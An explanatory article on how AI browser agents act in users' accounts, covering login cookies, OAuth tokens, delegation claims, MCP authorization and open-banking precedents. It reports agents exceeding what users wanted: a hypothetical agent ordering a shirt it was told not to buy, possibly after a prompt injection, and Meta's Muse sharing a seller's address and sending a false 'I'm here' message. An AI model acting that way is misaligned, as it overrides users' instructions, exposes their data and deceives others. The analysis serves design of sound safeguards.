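# Consent and Authorization for AI Agents That Browse the Web

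## What does it mean for an agent's action on a website to be intended?

A browser agent is an AI system that uses web pages as a person would, by reading, clicking and typing. People use them to compare prices, fill in forms, book appointments and buy things, often in accounts that hold their name, address and card number. Most websites are designed on the assumption that the person who logs in also makes the choices, so a click on "place order" counts as the account holder's decision. When an agent clicks, the click still comes from the right account, but software made it, following an instruction the website never received. Consent and authorization for browser agents concern how the people and companies involved can establish that the account holder wanted what the agent did.

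Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article republished by Fortune. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer can point to an order from the user's account, the company behind the agent can point to the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can point to the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but none of them links the charge to the task the user set.

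The shirt purchase is hypothetical, and Luitel does not specify why the agent made it. The agent might have misread the instruction or lost track of it partway through the task. It might also have encountered a prompt injection, which is text in a page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), writing about a US Senate bill on AI agents, warns that bad actors may use this weakness to make agents buy things their users never authorized. The retailer's order record could look the same in each case.

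### Agents now in use

Meta released an agent called Muse in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse uses its own browser on a computer in the cloud to fill in forms, negotiate and pay with a one-time card number, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI launched agents called Dots the same month. Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026) describes how a Dot can notice that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, look up the shop's price-matching policy and draft a refund request.

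In November, Reuters tested Muse with a $200 budget for gifts for five fictional relatives. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) reports that Muse bought five items, including a $32.64 pillow and a $68 pair of sneakers, and got stuck 11 times while trying to complete a purchase. It asked for approval before buying. Muse had passed 10 million downloads by then. Agents of all kinds still handle only 0.4% of online transactions worldwide, according to a CNBC figure cited in etailment's *KI-Shopping-Agenten* (2026).

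Both Meta and OpenAI describe their agents as asking the user before they pay. That step would have caught the shirt if it worked and the user read it. But users can loosen the settings. With Dots, they can write their own rules about which actions need approval, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. The companies also want fewer interruptions. When OpenAI opened Dots to more subscribers on December 2, it advertised that a Dot had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, according to a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). OpenAI added that Dots still check before important actions. Much therefore depends on whether the user's earlier permission covers the current purchase.

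### What the user, the operator and the website can see

The user is the person for whom the agent acts and whose account or money it uses. Only the user knows what they wanted, but they may know little about what the agent is doing, because people hand over tasks so they can stop watching them. Meta promises a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do, and Dots have an activity view, but the user has to open and read these. A user who doesn't may only learn that the agent bought the shirt when they see the charge.

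The operator is the company that runs the agent. It has a record of the conversation, including the words "do not buy it", and it can log the pages the agent loaded and the buttons it clicked. It cannot see the retailer's systems, and it knows only the wishes the user has expressed. Meta and OpenAI developed the models behind the agents they run, but elsewhere the work is more divided. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts and points out that one agent may combine a model, plug-ins and other software from several contributors. The logs needed to review a decision may then belong to a company other than the operator.

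The website is the online service on which the agent acts, including the business behind it. In Luitel's case this is the retailer, which has the account, the item, the delivery address and the time of the order, but not the conversation with the agent. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, told Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that after a login retailers "can't help but think it's you" making the purchase. Painter has a commercial interest in stronger identity checks, but his remark fairly describes how ordinary logins work.

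The payment service sees even less, only a merchant, an amount and a card. Luitel concludes that each company can verify only its own part of what happened, and that settling the dispute requires evidence covering all of them, such as signed records that track a task from one company to the next.

### Login, cookies and sessions

A website receives each page request separately and uses login to link the requests that come from the same user. The user types a password, perhaps with a code from a phone, and the website checks them once. It then sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores and attaches to every later request. The website uses the cookie to find the matching account and responds as if the user had just typed the password again. The session is the period after login in which this works. It ends when the user logs out, when the website cancels it or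 when it expires, which on some sites takes weeks.

While a session lasts, anyone or anything holding its login cookie can enter the account without the password or the second-factor code. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* makes this point about ChatGPT's cloud browser, which ChatGPT operates on a remote computer for paying users. The browser has been able to log in to websites since August 25, 2026. The user types the password into a secure form, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the model cannot see it, but the login cookie stays in the remote browser for later tasks.

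An agent can also work inside a session the user already has. OpenAI offers a Chrome extension that lets ChatGPT use the user's cookies, open tabs and signed-in accounts. Under either arrangement, the retailer receives a valid cookie for the right account. Hiding the password from the model makes the password harder to steal, but it doesn't limit what the agent does once it is signed in.

Suppose the user had signed in to the shirt retailer a week earlier so that the agent could track a parcel. That session might still be active when the user asks the agent to search for a shirt. An ordinary login cookie identifies the account but doesn't record why the user signed in, so the retailer's server would treat a checkout request the same way it treated the parcel-tracking request.

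### Authentication, authorization, consent and intent

In ordinary online shopping, these four things tend to happen together. One person logs in, picks an item and pays, so nobody needs to ask which step showed which of the four. A legal analysis on Mondaq argues that agents separate identity, authority and intent, and the shirt order shows where this happens.

**Authentication** means establishing who or what is making a request. The retailer did this in a limited sense. It could tell from the cookie that the request was tied to the user's account, but not whether a person or a program was clicking.

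**Authorization** means establishing what that party may do. A signed-in customer with a stored card may check out, so the order passed this test too. Luitel describes the same problem with an access token, a credential that lets a program use a service within stated limits. The user may have approved a token that permits checkout weeks ago, and it is still valid on the day they ask only for a search. The ban on buying stays within the operator's systems. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) treats credential checks as necessary and adds a question they rarely cover, whether the user's current request justifies this particular action.

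**Consent** is the user's agreement to a stated action or range of actions. The user agreed to a search and expressly withheld agreement to a purchase. A retailer might reply that the user had agreed to something broader earlier. *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, by Thubron, reports that once a customer has authorized Target's Gemini-based shopping agent, Target's terms class whatever it buys as "transactions authorized by you", but do not guarantee that the agent will act as the customer intends. Such a clause may affect who is liable for the cost of the shirt, but it is very weak evidence of what the customer wanted on a given afternoon.

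**Intent** is what the user wanted done, and it may be narrower than what the user agreed to. The shirt is an easy case because the user stated the limit. Mondaq describes a harder case, in which a user asks an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. It is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The agent has followed its substitution rule and stayed within its spending limit, but the user may still sincerely say they never wanted this purchase.

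The toner example also shows that "authorized" has two meanings. Engineers use it for what a system permits, while lawyers use it for what the user's words and conduct gave the agent power to do. A settings page shows only part of that power. For example, a recorded limit of $500 for office supplies doesn't establish whether the agent may sign up for a bundled subscription or switch to a new merchant.

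### Authorized but unintended

A case similar to the toner one happened within days of Muse's launch. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let the agent handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup, all without Robb's knowledge. The buyer came to the building at about 9:15 pm. Twelve minutes later, Robb's account sent the buyer an automated message saying "Yep, I'm here!", which was false. The times come from Robb's screenshots, as reported in Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*.

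In early coverage, Sood (2026), *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, left open whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authorization it already had. A later Associated Press report, relayed in Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, suggests that it already had authorization. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, and his address was already in the pickup details. But he had assumed that the agent would still ask before it accepted an offer or passed on personal information. Muse therefore had permission to use his account, even though Robb did not want a stranger at his door.

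Mediafax also mentions a case closer to that of the shirt, in which Muse proposed a price $100 below the minimum its user had set. Meta acknowledged that error. To prevent such mistakes, software can check an offer against the minimum before sending it, but it could not have checked Robb's expectation, because he had not stated it.

Visa, which sells payment services for agents, ran 22 models through 15 simulated shopping scenarios in which the customer left some requirements unsaid. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. So about 23 of every 100 runs ended in a purchase that did not meet Visa's standard. Some of those products may have suited the customer, since a model also failed if it bought without finding out enough first. Even so, models guess at unstated wishes and then pay often enough that this is worth planning for.

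*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) distinguishes whether an action stays within its budget and permitted tools, which a system can test, from whether it is what the user wanted, which a system can only estimate. The paper objects to calling intent "verified" at all, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind before or after the action. This argument is persuasive for the toner and for Robb's keyboard, but less so for the shirt. A program could enforce "Do not buy it" without guessing anyone's state of mind, provided the operator had turned the words into a rule that the agent could not override.

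### The website's permission is separate

The user's agreement does not bind the website. When users of Meta's Muse tried to shop on Amazon, they saw the message "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta's AI Agent Tried to Shop on Amazon. Amazon Wasn't Having It*. Those users had authorized Muse, so "unauthorized" here means only that Amazon had not. Amazon told Reuters that Muse appears to capture customers' credentials and scrape account data; Meta declined to comment on those assertions.

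Walmart and Sephora admit shopping agents, while eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's restrict or block them, etailment reports. A site can also block an agent by accident. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart's human-verification checks have stopped Muse, although Walmart is one of the agent's partners and says it did not intend the block. Users may not be able to tell a deliberate ban from a misfiring security check.

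In the shirt order, the retailer accepted a purchase that the user had refused, which is the reverse of the Amazon case. A website's willingness to deal with an agent is not evidence that the user wanted a particular order. According to etailment, Coach and Gap let agents browse but not check out. On either site, the agent could have found the shirt but not bought it, as the user asked, though the shop would have blocked the purchase for its own reasons rather than because the user had refused it.

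## How does OAuth record that a person has delegated access?

Coach and Gap have decided for all their customers that agents may browse but not check out. With OAuth, a user can set a similar limit for a single program, if the website offers it. OAuth is a standard way for a person to give a program limited access to an account. The program receives an access token instead of the password. People use OAuth when they let a calendar app read their email or a budgeting app read their bank transactions.

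Before OAuth, a program that needed access to someone's account asked for the password and logged in as that person. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form, and can do everything the account holder can do. The account holder can cut off one program only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any of these programs exposes the account and any other account with the same password. With OAuth, a person who wants a budgeting program to read their bank transactions logs in only at the bank, and the bank issues the program a token for the transaction history.

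*OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) defines the version that OAuth 2.1 would replace. In October 2026, OAuth 2.1 was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft mostly gathers a decade of security fixes into one document and drops features that turned out to be unsafe.

In OAuth, the user is the "resource owner" and the software that the operator runs is the "client". The website acts as both the authorization server, which logs the user in and issues tokens, and the resource server, which holds the orders, messages or files and accepts the tokens. Tokens normally work with an API, the interface that a service offers to programs in place of web pages. An agent that clicks through the ordinary shop pages uses a login cookie instead of a token.

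### From the consent screen to the token

Suppose the user from the shirt example connected the agent to the retailer in November so that it could track parcels and reorder socks. The authorization code flow, the usual form of OAuth when a person is involved, does this in five steps.

1. The agent's software sends the user's browser to the retailer's authorization page. The request carries the software's ID, the permissions it wants and the address to which the retailer should return the browser. The retailer learns which program is asking and for what. The user can see from the address bar that they are on the retailer's own site. The software has learned nothing yet.

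2. The user logs in, and the retailer shows a consent screen, perhaps with the words "Assistant wants to view your orders and place orders for you". The user learns the program's name and the permissions, in whatever terms the retailer has chosen. The retailer learns who the user is and what they decided. The software sees neither the password nor any second-factor code.

3. The retailer sends the browser back to the software's address with an authorization code attached. The software now knows that the user agreed; after a refusal it would receive an error. The code gives no access to the account by itself. Hardt and colleagues recommend that it expire within ten minutes, and the retailer must accept it only once. The user sees little more than a return to the agent's app.

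4. The software sends the code directly to the retailer's authorization server and gets an access token in exchange. The reply normally includes the token's lifetime, and it must list the permissions if they differ from those the software requested. The software thus learns what it may do. The retailer learns that the program redeeming the code is the one that started the process. The user sees none of this.

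5. The software attaches the token to each request, for example a request to list recent orders. The retailer checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request. It learns that an approved program wants the list, but not why. The user finds out only if the operator or the retailer tells them.

The retailer can match the two ends of the process because of PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange. Before the flow starts, the software generates a random string of at least 43 characters, called the code verifier, and keeps it secret. It sends the retailer only a scrambled version, the code challenge:

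code challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code verifier))

SHA-256 is a function that is easy to compute but, in practice, impossible to reverse. BASE64URL writes the result in characters that are safe in a web address. When the software redeems the authorization code, it also sends the verifier. The retailer repeats the calculation on the verifier and compares the result with the challenge. Someone who stole the code from the browser would not have the verifier, so the retailer would reject the request.

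PKCE does not show that a person pressed "allow". If the user is already logged in to a retailer, a browser agent working in that session could load the consent page and press the button itself. The user may also see the page only once, because Hardt and colleagues let the authorization server skip the prompt on later occasions, though they advise first considering how certain the program's identity is.

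### What a token permits and for how long

A scope is a named permission attached to the token, such as `orders:read`. OAuth has a parameter for scopes but doesn't define their values, so each service defines its own. `orders:write` might let a program edit a delivery note at one shop and spend any amount at another. The consent screen has to put these names into ordinary language, and the user agrees to that wording.

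The retailer also decides whether a new token covers only what the user has just approved or includes permissions they gave the same program earlier. A user who allowed ordering in November, and in December approves a request only to read orders, could therefore give the agent a token that allows both.

The audience is the service that should accept the token. A shoe shop that checks the audience should reject a token for the shirt retailer. The check matters because most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Hardt and colleagues recommend tying tokens to a cryptographic key that the program holds, so a thief would also need the key.

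Access tokens are usually short-lived. The sample in the OAuth 2.1 draft lasts one hour. But the software may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without involving the user. The new token cannot go beyond the permissions the user originally granted. The retailer decides how long the refresh token lasts and can extend that period when the token is used. The draft gives the example of a refresh token that stays valid as long as the software uses it at least once every seven days. An agent that checks on parcels every morning could keep such a token valid for years. The one-hour limit reduces the damage from a stolen access token, but it does very little to ensure that the user still approves of the agent's access.

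### A token that names both the user and the agent

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are lists of named values with a digital signature that lets the receiver detect any change. In January 2020, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defined a value called `act`, for "actor". A token for the shirt retailer could use it like this:

```
{
  "iss": "shirt-retailer-login",
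  "aud": "shirt-retailer-orders",
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent-17" },
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796482800
}
```

Here `sub`, the subject, is the customer, and `act` is the agent using the customer's authority. The retailer's login service issued the token, and its order service is the audience. The agent may read orders but not place them. The last line gives the expiry time, 3 p.m. UTC on December 5, 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970.

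Without the `act` line, the same token would name only customer-4821. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. Within the limits of the token, the retailer cannot distinguish the agent from the customer. Under delegation, the agent uses the customer's authority but keeps its own identity. An impersonation token can still have a narrow scope and expire quickly, so it is much safer than a shared password. But the retailer could not use it to apply a separate rule to agents, such as requiring confirmation for orders above $100, or to work out afterwards which orders the customer placed personally.

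Ordinary OAuth tokens often have no `act` value but do carry a `client_id`, which identifies the software that requested the token. If an operator runs thousands of agents under one registration, the retailer could tell from the `client_id` that the operator's software sent an order, but not which agent was responsible. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an independent engineer's draft (McGuinness, 2026), proposes that the token separately identify the registered software, the person who gives the authority and the party that exercises it.

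### Passing part of a task to another agent

Token Exchange also defines how software can obtain a token that names both the user and the agent. The software sends the authorization server one token that represents the user and another that identifies the agent. It can also name the service it wants to reach and ask for a narrower scope. The server then decides whether to issue the token. If the software sends only the user's token, the exchange can only result in impersonation.

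An agent could use this to hand over part of a job. For example, a shopping agent with permission to read and place orders might get a read-only token, valid for one minute, for a second agent that looks up the sizes the user bought before. The new token could name the second agent as the current actor and list the shopping agent as an earlier one.

Jones and colleagues require the retailer to base its decision on the current actor and the token's main contents, and to treat earlier actors as background information. A retailer that trusts the second agent therefore could not refuse the request just because it distrusts the shopping agent. This is a weakness if a prompt injection has caused the shopping agent to pass on a bad instruction. The narrower scope would still limit the damage, since the second agent could not buy anything.

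### One shirt, one seller and $30

A scope isn't detailed enough to express most shopping instructions. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension from 2023, lets the software send a structured description under the name `authorization_details`. Each website would define its own field names, but a description for an agent asked to buy a particular shirt might look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [
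  {
    "type": "purchase",
    "seller": "Example Shirts",
    "item": "blue-oxford-medium",
    "quantity": 1,
    "max_total": "30.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  }
]
```

The equivalent request with a broad scope is a single line:

```
scope=orders:write
```

On a marketplace where `orders:write` covers any purchase, the two would have quite different effects.

| The agent tries to buy | With `orders:write` | With the detailed request |
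|---|---|---|
| The blue shirt for $28 | Allowed | Allowed |
| The blue shirt for $34 | Allowed | Refused |
| A green shirt for $28 | Allowed | Refused |
| The blue shirt for $28 from another seller | Allowed | Refused |
| The blue shirt for $28 a second time | Allowed | Refused only if the website tracks the first order |

To enforce the limit in the last row, the website has to record that the agent has already bought the one shirt, because a token does not expire when the agent uses it. The website also has to enforce the other limits. A $30 maximum has no effect if the order system checks only the token's signature and expiry time.

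Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, propose using `authorization_details` to carry a rule that the website evaluates on each of the agent's requests. One of their examples lets an agent add something to a cart if the amount is no more than $50, so the website would refuse a $60 item whatever the agent's language model decides. They assume that the agent's software is trustworthy but its language model is not.

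This is a much stronger control than a sentence in the agent's instructions. But the agent submits the rule, so if the model has misunderstood the user and the software asks for a $500 limit, the website will enforce that limit. The user's best chance to notice the mistake is on the consent screen, where the authorization server shows its interpretation of the request.

The agent should not have requested any purchase permission for the original shirt task, because the user wanted a search and access to the catalogue would have been enough. Narrow permissions protect the user only if the agent does not also hold a broad one from an earlier task.

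### Approval on a separate device

A cloud agent may find the right shirt hours after the user has closed the app, when no browser is open to show a consent screen. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is an OpenID standard for this situation. The agent's software contacts the authorization server directly and identifies the user. The server sends a prompt to the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses. The software then receives a token or a refusal.

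South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, considers CIBA well suited to agents because they can do other work while they wait for the person's answer. An agent can check for the answer at intervals, be notified when it is ready, or receive it directly. The prompt shown to the person can include a short message, such as "Buy one blue shirt from Example Shirts for $28".

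An approval of this kind happens much closer to the purchase than a consent screen from the previous month, so it is better evidence of what the user wants now. However, CIBA's original purpose was narrower. Liu and colleagues point out that it focuses on authenticating the user, and they would extend the prompt to show the rule the user is approving. They also make CIBA optional in their framework, so an agent could not count on every website supporting it.

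### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A retailer can run an MCP server with functions such as "search the catalogue" and "place an order", which the agent calls instead of clicking buttons. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use MCP, but developers have clearly adopted it.

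MCP's initial design did not include authentication, but its authorization rules now build on OAuth 2.1. According to AuthZed, which sells authorization software, the AI application acts as the OAuth client, the MCP server acts as the resource server, and every client that can use PKCE must do so. In an ordinary deployment, the user authorizes each application separately for each server.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes authorization optional. Its rules don't cover connections that use a local input and output channel, where the software should instead take its credentials from the computer's environment. The protocol's current revision came out on July 28, 2026. Descope, a vendor in this market, describes the revision's authorization rules as mostly the same, with some additions.

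Several of the additions address a problem that agents make worse. An agent may connect to dozens of MCP servers that rely on different authorization servers, and a malicious one could try to obtain a code or credential meant for another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP clients must now check the issuer's name when an authorization response includes it. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients, in its list of changes, from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another.

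The revision also changes how software identifies itself. Under the earlier method, Dynamic Client Registration, any program could register automatically and receive an ID. South objects that this produces large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer. A user could then see a consent screen for "Assistant" with no assurance about who runs it. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* reports that the revision deprecates Dynamic Client Registration in favor of Client ID Metadata Documents, though the earlier method remains available for older systems. Under the new method, the software's ID is a web address where it publishes its details, so the retailer can at least connect the request to whoever controls that address.

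MCP's authorization rules cover only the link between the application and the MCP server. If that server then calls another service, such as GitHub or Salesforce, it needs further authorization there. South found that developers often relied on custom solutions for this second link. Depending on the solution, the other service might receive a credential for the MCP server and have no way to determine which agent, or even which user, was behind the request.

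In workplaces, the individual consent screen may disappear. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced in June that an MCP extension for employers was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. The employer chooses which MCP servers its staff may use, and an employee gets access to all of them with a single login. Carleton presents this as a remedy for repeated consent prompts, which is reasonable when the data belongs to the employer. But a token from such a system reflects the employer's policy and does not show that the employee agreed to that particular connection.

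### Drafts on acting for a user

There is still no finished standard for representing an AI agent that acts for a person across different services. An early proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, so that a service could verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a specific person, and that the person has given it the necessary permissions.

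The IETF drafts from 2026 address smaller parts of the problem. McGuinness argues that existing specifications have no consistent way to show the actor across different kinds of token, and proposes a common format. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that pass through several agents. Under Token Exchange, a token can list earlier actors, but there are no common rules for preserving and checking the list from one exchange to the next. The draft defines six options, which disclose either all or part of the chain.

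The framework by Liu and colleagues is the most ambitious because it combines agent identity, user consent, spending rules and delegation between agents. It relies on other unfinished drafts. One of them, from the IETF's OAuth working group, would let an agent take proof of the user's login at one company and present it to another company's authorization server.

These three drafts are individual submissions, which the IETF has not endorsed. Drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. The April version of McGuinness's draft ran until November 1, 2026, and the version by Prasad and colleagues runs until December 17. A website that wants to accept two-party tokens today can use the `act` value from 2020, but it has to agree on the details with each operator.

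### Where OAuth is enough and where it falls short

In the white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South concludes that OAuth 2.1 works well when the user is present and the agent stays within a single "trust domain", a set of systems under common control. A typical example is an office assistant that looks up a customer in the company's database and then updates a project plan. The conclusion also covers consumers who use an AI tool to access their own accounts, and South regards the OAuth consent screen as their main way to delegate authority.

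The difficulties begin when an agent works across several organizations, continues for hours without the user or passes tasks to other agents. An agent in a shared chat channel may also take instructions from ten people with different permissions, but OAuth assumes that a single user grants access. South also warns that people who get a stream of permission requests will start approving them by reflex, and that agents working through a browser bypass API permissions.

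South's conclusion about controlling access is sound. But the shirt order involves one user, one agent and one shop, which is close to the consumer case that South considers manageable. OAuth could work as designed in that order and still not prevent the unwanted purchase.

### Access from November, an instruction from December

The access the user granted in November to reorder socks still works in December, when they ask the agent only to search for shirts. The agent can use its refresh token to get a new access token with the `orders:write` scope, and the retailer will accept an order because the token doesn't include the newer instruction.

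This follows from a design choice that Hardt and colleagues present as an advantage. The authorization server evaluates its policies when it creates a token, so the resource server can later just check that the token is valid. This saves work on every request and suits a budgeting app that does the same thing each night, but an agent's task can change with every message. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it, while agents can devise actions that no scope was written to cover. They propose checking the agent's authority again at each request, using conditions that can change. But someone would still have to turn the user's latest message into one of those conditions.

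Issuing a new, narrow token for every task would match the permission more closely to the instruction, but users would see more consent screens. The two could still differ. In the sample token from Liu and colleagues, the user approves "Add items under $50 to cart" at 10:23 a.m., and the token remains valid until 11:59 that night. If the user told the agent at noon to stop adding items, the token would still permit the agent to add them for almost twelve hours, unless someone cancelled it.

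## Why do agents that use web pages fall outside these controls?

A token that stays valid after the agent has carried out the user's instruction is still limited by its list of permissions. An ordinary login cookie has no such list, so an agent that signed in to track a parcel can also read old orders, change the delivery address, spend a gift card balance or close the account.

An agent in the user's own browser may have access to far more, because that browser can be logged in to email, a bank and a dozen shops. Email is the most sensitive of these, since many websites let people reset a password through a link sent to their inbox. An agent that can read the inbox could get into accounts the user never gave it access to. The operator can block such actions in its own software, but the websites can't check whether it has.

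South describes a button click or a submitted form in traditional software as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent first has to interpret a loosely worded request, which may come with a document or a voice message. The website still receives a click, but the click reflects the agent's interpretation of the request.

### Checking an order and buying one item

Suppose a customer asks an agent to check whether last week's order has shipped, and then to buy one pair of socks for up to $12. The table compares an OAuth client permitted to do only these two things with a browser agent in the customer's session. We assume that the retailer offers and enforces detailed permissions.

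| Step | OAuth client | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting | The retailer sees a named program acting for the customer, and can refuse that program | The retailer sees the customer's cookie, and can end the session |
| Checking the order | It can return the shipping status and nothing else | It sends the whole order page, which may include the address and earlier purchases |
| Buying the socks | It can check the item, the quantity and the $12 limit | It can apply only the rules it applies to every customer |
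| Buying a $60 coat as well | It refuses | It accepts, if the stored card works |
| Changing the delivery address | It refuses | It accepts, unless it asks every customer for a password first |

The retailer has to build a good deal of software to support the approach in the middle column. The approach in the right-hand column requires nothing new, so a browser agent can work on almost any shop's website. If the retailer can recognize the agent, for instance by its cryptographically signed requests, the retailer could treat that session differently.

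### Signs that a person is acting

Websites and browsers use several signals to guess whether a person is behind an action. When someone clicks, the browser sends the page an event with a property called `isTrusted`, which is true if the browser generated the event from input and false if a script on the page created it. But an agent can control Chrome through the browser's debugging interface, and Chrome then generates the agent's clicks and marks them as trusted. A true value is therefore very little evidence that a person clicked, although a false value is good evidence of software. Some websites also examine mouse movements and typing rhythm, but software can imitate these, and people who use screen readers may not produce the usual patterns.

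"User activation" is the browser's record that someone has recently clicked or pressed a key. To stop pages from acting unprompted, browsers require it before a page may open a pop-up window or go full screen. In Chrome, it lasts for about five seconds. An agent's click counts if the browser treats it as real input, and the record doesn't include what the click was for. Newer interfaces have the same weakness. Dominic Farolino of Google, who works on a browser interface for agents, acknowledged in August that the interface cannot verify whether a human is in control, according to W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), a review record from the web standards body's Technical Architecture Group.

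Asking for the password again is more informative, provided the agent cannot supply it. If the operator or a password manager fills it in, the website receives the same characters as if the user had typed them. If the user has to type it, they were at least present, though they may not have looked at the order they were authorizing.

Passkeys are the strongest signal of the group. A passkey is a cryptographic key that the user's device or password manager keeps for one website. When the user logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it after the user unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. An agent can click "sign in with passkey", but it can't provide the fingerprint. But software that holds the key and can approve its use could sign without the user. And in an ordinary passkey login, the signature covers the challenge and the website's identity, so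 it doesn't show whether the user wanted socks or a coat.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles and automatic checks meant to separate people from programs, have lost much of their value. AI models can solve many of the puzzles, and an agent can hand the others to its user, so passing shows at most that a person helped at that moment. CAPTCHAs may also block an agent that the website wants to admit, as happened to Muse at Walmart.

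These signals also depend on where the browser runs. An agent on the user's laptop shares the laptop's internet address, cookies and perhaps its passkeys, and the user may be clicking in the same window, so the retailer has little reason to suspect anything. An agent in the operator's cloud usually connects from a data center, in a browser the retailer has not seen before, so the retailer may ask for a fresh login or a code. Once the user provides it, the cloud session allows the same actions as any other. If the user takes control of the remote browser, their clicks also reach the page through the operator's software, and the retailer may be unable to tell them from the agent's.

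### Budgeting apps and bank passwords

Banks had a similar problem long before AI agents. Budgeting apps logged in with customers' online banking passwords and copied balances and transactions from the pages, a practice called screen scraping. The apps only needed to read account data, but the passwords didn't limit them to reading.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, gave licensed companies a right to access payment accounts with the customer's consent. Technical standards that took effect in 2019 required those companies to identify themselves to the bank. Matheson's *PSD3 and PSR Published* lists the uneven performance of open banking among the problems that the EU's new legislation addresses.

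That legislation includes a Payment Services Regulation. Its agreed text requires banks to maintain a dedicated interface, with some exceptions, and to give customers a dashboard for monitoring and withdrawing access, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published*. Binar's *PSD3 PSR End of PSD2 Era* adds that the text prohibits screen scraping and lets companies retrieve only the data they need.

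The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on October 29, 2026. The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for December 14. Even if the regulation passes then, the open banking changes are expected to start applying only between November 2028 and January 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

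The United States tried to follow in October 2024 with a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It required banks above a certain size to share data, including 24 months of transactions, electronically with customers and with companies those customers authorize, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. Access would lapse after a year unless the customer renewed it, and the CFPB wanted customers to be able to withdraw it easily. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Reconsiders Section 1033 Rule* (2025) describes the rule as discouraging screen scraping, which is weaker than a ban.

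After banks sued, a federal court in Kentucky stayed the compliance dates on October 29, 2025, and barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, according to the agency's *Personal financial data rights*. The first deadline, April 1, 2026, therefore passed without effect. The CFPB had meanwhile begun to reconsider the rule, and in August 2026 it sent a new proposal to the White House for review. Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* notes that the contents were not yet public and that a comment period would follow publication. The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) asks, among other things, who may act as a consumer's "representative", and the answer could affect companies whose agents fetch bank data for their users.

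American banks continue to negotiate private access agreements with data companies rather than wait for the rule, covering liability, security, audits and fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*.

The history of screen scraping shows that an industry can replace shared passwords with narrower access, but doing so takes many years and either a legal duty or a contract that both sides want. This history is weaker evidence about what shops will do. Banks are licensed and hold fairly similar data, so a regulator can specify what their interfaces must provide. Shops sell very different products, and no comparable law requires them to open an interface to agents.

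The old budgeting apps mostly followed fixed code for reading balances, while a browser agent chooses its next step as it goes, so unused powers in a session are more worrying when an agent holds them. A bank interface would also not solve the problem of November's permission and December's instruction, because it controls access and has no way to verify that the customer wanted a particular payment.

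### A separate login for the agent

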